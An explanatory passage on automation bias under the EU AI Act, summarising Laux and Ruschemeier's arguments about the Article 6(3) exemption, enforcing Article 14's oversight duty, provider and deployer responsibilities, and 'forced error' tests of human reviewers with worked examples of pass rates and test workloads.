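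Article 6(3) of the AI Act further weakens the protection against automation bias. A system in one of the Annex III areas can avoid high-risk status if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk and it meets one of several conditions. One condition covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may defer to such a system during that review. Article 14's clause on automation bias would not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. No authority checks the provider's judgment before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

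### Proving that a reviewer was unaware

Laux and Ruschemeier are mainly concerned with enforcement. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a state of mind, and a provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have complied. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to find out whether its measures work. The students in Skitka's study ignored instructions to verify, which suggests that a simple warning would often fail that test.

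Showing afterwards that bias caused a particular mistake is harder still. One wrong approval could come from automation bias, tiredness or ignorance of a rule. Psychologists normally detect a bias by studying many decisions, and recreating a company's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps on their decisions for lapses of attention. If each file took minutes to read, approvals eight seconds apart would suggest that the overseer had not read them properly.

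The court may also have no correct answer to compare with the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a provider considers selection unfair if the rate for women is below 80 percent of the rate for men. If a company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent, which fails the provider's test. The company's overseer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold. This difficulty is smaller in sanctions screening, where the customer either is or is not the person on the list.

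Responsibility for the bias is also split awkwardly between provider and deployer. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, yet the bias occurs at the deployer's premises. The provider controls the screen and the manual, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the time each reviewer gets. If a gas company gives one operator 600 AI alerts a day, the provider may have done everything Article 14 requires even though nobody could review that many alerts properly.

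Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a duty here too, because the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. They call this interpretation plausible, and no court has confirmed it. An explicit duty to match the number of alerts to the number of reviewers would be easier to enforce than a duty about awareness of automation bias, because an inspector could count the alerts and the reviewers.

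### Testing oversight before use

Like Green, Laux and Ruschemeier propose finding out whether people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. They call an empirical test of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the causes and remedies of automation bias that psychologists have verified. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. The oversight standard is unfinished, so it could still include such a reference.

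AESIA describes a practical form of the test, a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before release and in training to see who notices them. AESIA wants the test cases to match those in real use. Enbridge's simulator would not have met that condition because it lacked the leak software's alarms.

A short test can rule out the worst oversight arrangements. Suppose each overseer sees 20 wrong outputs mixed in with correct ones and must catch at least 16. An overseer who catches half of wrong outputs on average has less than a 1 percent chance of passing, while one who catches 90 percent has about a 96 percent chance. One who catches 70 percent would still pass about one time in four. The company also needs to limit how many correct outputs an overseer may reject, because otherwise an overseer could pass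 by rejecting everything.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real one. That is sensible for a gas network. An exporter has more freedom to test during ordinary work, since a fictitious order has no goods behind it and the order system can block its release. Such tests give more realistic results, because people who know they are being tested expect to find mistakes.

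Realistic tests also take longer. At three minutes per case, a test with 20 wrong outputs among 100 takes each overseer five hours. If only 2 percent of the outputs are wrong, which is closer to a good system's error rate, the overseer must review 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors, and the test takes 50 hours.
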